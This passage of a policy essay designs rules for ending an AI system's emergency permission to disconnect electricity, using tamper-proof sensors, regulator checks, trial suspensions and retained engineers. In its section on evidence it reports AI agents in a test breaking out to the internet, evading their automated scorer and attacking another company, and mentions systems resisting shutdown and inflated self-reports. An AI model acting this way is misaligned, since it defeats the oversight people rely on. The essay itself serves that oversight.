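*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI system act through an operating company, owned by a holding company that a person controls. That person could veto the system's actions or shut it down, and its legal standing would be conditional and revocable. The article concedes that withdrawing that standing would be costly, because contracts and property claims build up around it. The structure makes clear who can end the arrangement, but it doesn't oblige that person to do so when a crisis passes, and ending it will probably have become more costly by then.

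### Four designs for the electricity operator

The invented electricity operator can illustrate a fuller rule. Its AI system is allowed to disconnect streets without an engineer's approval. At the start, about 40 false commands a week reach the operator's equipment, and the operator needs 26 weeks to install devices that reject them.

Parliament could let the permission last as long as the declared emergency. It could set a fixed date at the end of week 26. It could end the permission once the operator's logs show 15 or fewer false commands a week for six weeks in a row. Or it could combine these methods in one rule:

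- The permission ends after week 26 at the latest.
- It ends sooner if false commands stay at 15 or fewer a week for six weeks.
- The count comes from sensors that the AI system cannot alter.
- The energy regulator, which doesn't run the system, certifies the count within three days. If it misses the deadline, the published count takes effect anyway.
- Parliament may renew the permission only for named tasks, for 13 weeks at a time, and must publish its reasons for each task.

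The table shows when engineers would get their decisions back if parliament renewed nothing.

| What happens | With the declaration | Fixed date | Attack count | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks fall to about 8 a week after week 10 | When the government ends the emergency | Week 26 | About week 16 | About week 16 |
| Attacks settle at about 18 a week | When the government ends the emergency | Week 26 | After about 48 years on average | Week 26 |
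| Attacks continue at 40 a week | When the government ends the emergency | Week 26, in the middle of the attacks | Not while they continue | Week 26, in the middle of the attacks |
| Attacks stop after week 10, but the AI system reports 30 a week | When the government ends the emergency | Week 26 | Practically never | About week 16 |

Tying the AI system's permission to the emergency declaration works if the government ends emergencies promptly, but the American record gives little reason to expect that. It also means the permission lasts as long as the government wants any other power under the declaration.

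The fixed date returns the decisions unless somebody renews the AI's authority, but it can return them ten weeks late or in the middle of an attack. The attack count adjusts to events, but it fails if the threshold is below the new baseline or the logs are wrong.

Attackers can easily inflate a count of attempts, but this does less damage under the combined rule because the count can only make the end come sooner. By sending sixteen false commands every week, attackers can keep the AI system in charge until week 26 but no longer.

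The attackers could also stay quiet for six weeks, wait for the engineers to take over, and then strike. The rule therefore needs a way to restart the permission. This could happen as soon as the sensors record 26 false commands in a week, but only for the rest of the original 26 weeks, so that restarting the permission doesn't extend its deadline. If it ended in week 16 and restarted in week 20, it would still run out in week 26.

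If attacks are still at 40 a week when the limit is reached, parliament has to decide what to renew. Suppose that in the 26 weeks the AI system isolated the operator's own equipment 120 times, cut off residential streets 20 times, and never cut off a street with a clinic. Parliament might renew the permission to isolate equipment, because doing so affects few people and has to happen in seconds. It might let the permission to cut off streets with clinics lapse, and renew the permission to cut off residential streets only where the new devices are not yet in place.

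*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) offers support for this approach from American administrative law. Congress has to give an agency a principle to follow, and courts can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even when they can't judge the technical answer. The paper covers when to delegate and how to supervise it, not when to end a delegation, but the same requirements suit a renewal. The operator should have to state why engineers could not do each task in the past 13 weeks and what would have to change before they could. If it gives the same answer at the next renewal, parliament can ask why nothing has changed.

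Renewing an AI's authority task by task works only if the software can separate the tasks. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An electricity operator whose AI had a single on-off switch would similarly have to take back every decision or none. The operator should build separate permissions for each task before the emergency starts.

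The regulator, not the operator, should issue the keys that the switches check. It should send any renewal a week early so that attackers can't end the permission by blocking a message. Stopping the AI system doesn't recall commands it has already sent, so at the moment of return the switches should cancel any that are still waiting. Engineers should also receive a list of every street without power.

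The combined rule can't stop a government with a safe majority from renewing every task every 13 weeks. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal, as Ackerman proposes, would make that harder. So would a ban on renewing tasks the system had not performed, though a government could reasonably object that it needs some powers in reserve.

### When the AI system supplies the evidence

In the last row of the table, the AI system keeps reporting attacks after they have stopped. This can happen without any bad intention. If the operator's equipment receives 3,000 genuine commands a week and the system wrongly labels 1 percent of them as false, it will report about 30 attacks a week when there are none, which is twice the threshold. A system that is right 99 percent of the time could therefore stay in charge indefinitely.

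The operator can avoid this by counting something simpler, such as commands that lack a valid digital signature. A sensor could record these without anyone having to judge what the sender intended. It would miss attackers who had stolen a valid signature, so engineers should also check a random sample of the other commands by hand.

Using a second AI system to check the first is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Perez re-examined 24 incidents that both language models had classified the same way, and changed the classification in five. He had deliberately picked difficult cases, so the overall error rate was probably lower. But two models from different laboratories can evidently make the same mistake, so a regulator that checks one AI system with another may repeat the error.

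An AI system might also interfere with its own assessment. Perez describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, run with reduced safeguards, in which some 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, broke out to the internet and tried to evade the automated scorer grading them. About 700 of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A program that manages electricity switches may be far less capable than those agents, and only two of the 1,213 incidents Perez studied involved a system resisting an attempt to stop it. The operator is more likely to face unintended errors than interference, but sensors that the AI system cannot alter protect against both.

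### Testing the need by switching the system off

Accurate sensors can show that attacks are continuing, but not whether engineers could now deal with them themselves. This masking problem gets worse the better the system works. The most direct remedy is still a trial suspension, in which engineers take back decisions in some districts for a limited time.

A short trial without an accident is weak evidence of safety. Suppose engineers take over ten districts for a month and no attack causes a serious outage. A rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials, here ten district-months. The true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3 outages per district per month, or between three and four a year. To show that the rate was below about one outage per district every four years, the operator would need about 150 district-months without a serious outage,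 such as 25 districts for six months.

Comparing results per attack is faster. Suppose engineers in the trial districts contain 180 of 200 false commands, while the AI system contains 196 of 200 in similar districts. Parliament would then know that the system prevents about 16 more failures than engineers do in every 200 attacks. It should also compare how many streets lost power for no reason, because engineers who take a few minutes to check may make fewer such mistakes. A system that prevents 16 failures but needlessly cuts power to 30 streets may not be worth keeping.

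The people in the trial districts bear the risk. The operator can leave out districts with hospitals and compensate anyone who loses power because of the trial. It can also let the AI system act if no engineer has responded within five minutes. This would limit the damage but make the result harder to interpret, since engineers might come to rely on the system.

In an electricity network, an attack that engineers fail to contain in one district can also spread to its neighbours, harming people outside the trial and spoiling the comparison. The operator should therefore choose districts it can cut off from the rest of the network.

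Attackers who learn about a trial can wait it out or strike the districts without protection. Choosing districts at random and changing them every few days would make both tactics harder, but it would also mean not telling residents about a risk they had not agreed to. The regulator could approve the plan in secret and publish it afterwards, though some residents would reasonably resent that compromise.

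Drills are safer than live trials. Engineers could respond to recordings of past attacks without seeing what the AI system had done, and the regulator could compare their decisions with the system's. But an afternoon drill is weak evidence of how two tired engineers would handle a new kind of attack at three in the morning. The operator should probably start with drills and move to live trials only if the engineers do well.

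The law should state in advance which results would end the permission and how many outages would stop the trial. Otherwise, an operator that likes the system could call any result inconclusive. A trial in which engineers did badly would also be useful, because it would give parliament much better grounds for renewing the permission than the one-page notices that extend American emergencies.

### People who can take the work back

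After 26 weeks of leaving disconnections to software, engineers will be out of practice, and the operator may have cut the night shift. If nobody can do the work when the permission ends, parliament will almost certainly renew it, whatever reasons the law requires for renewal.

The law could require the operator to keep enough trained engineers on every shift and to let them handle a share of real disconnections each month. Trial suspensions would provide some of that practice. Because the operator would be paying people to do work that its AI system was already doing, perhaps better, it would have a strong incentive to cut staff. The regulator should therefore inspect the staff rosters as regularly as it counts the false commands.
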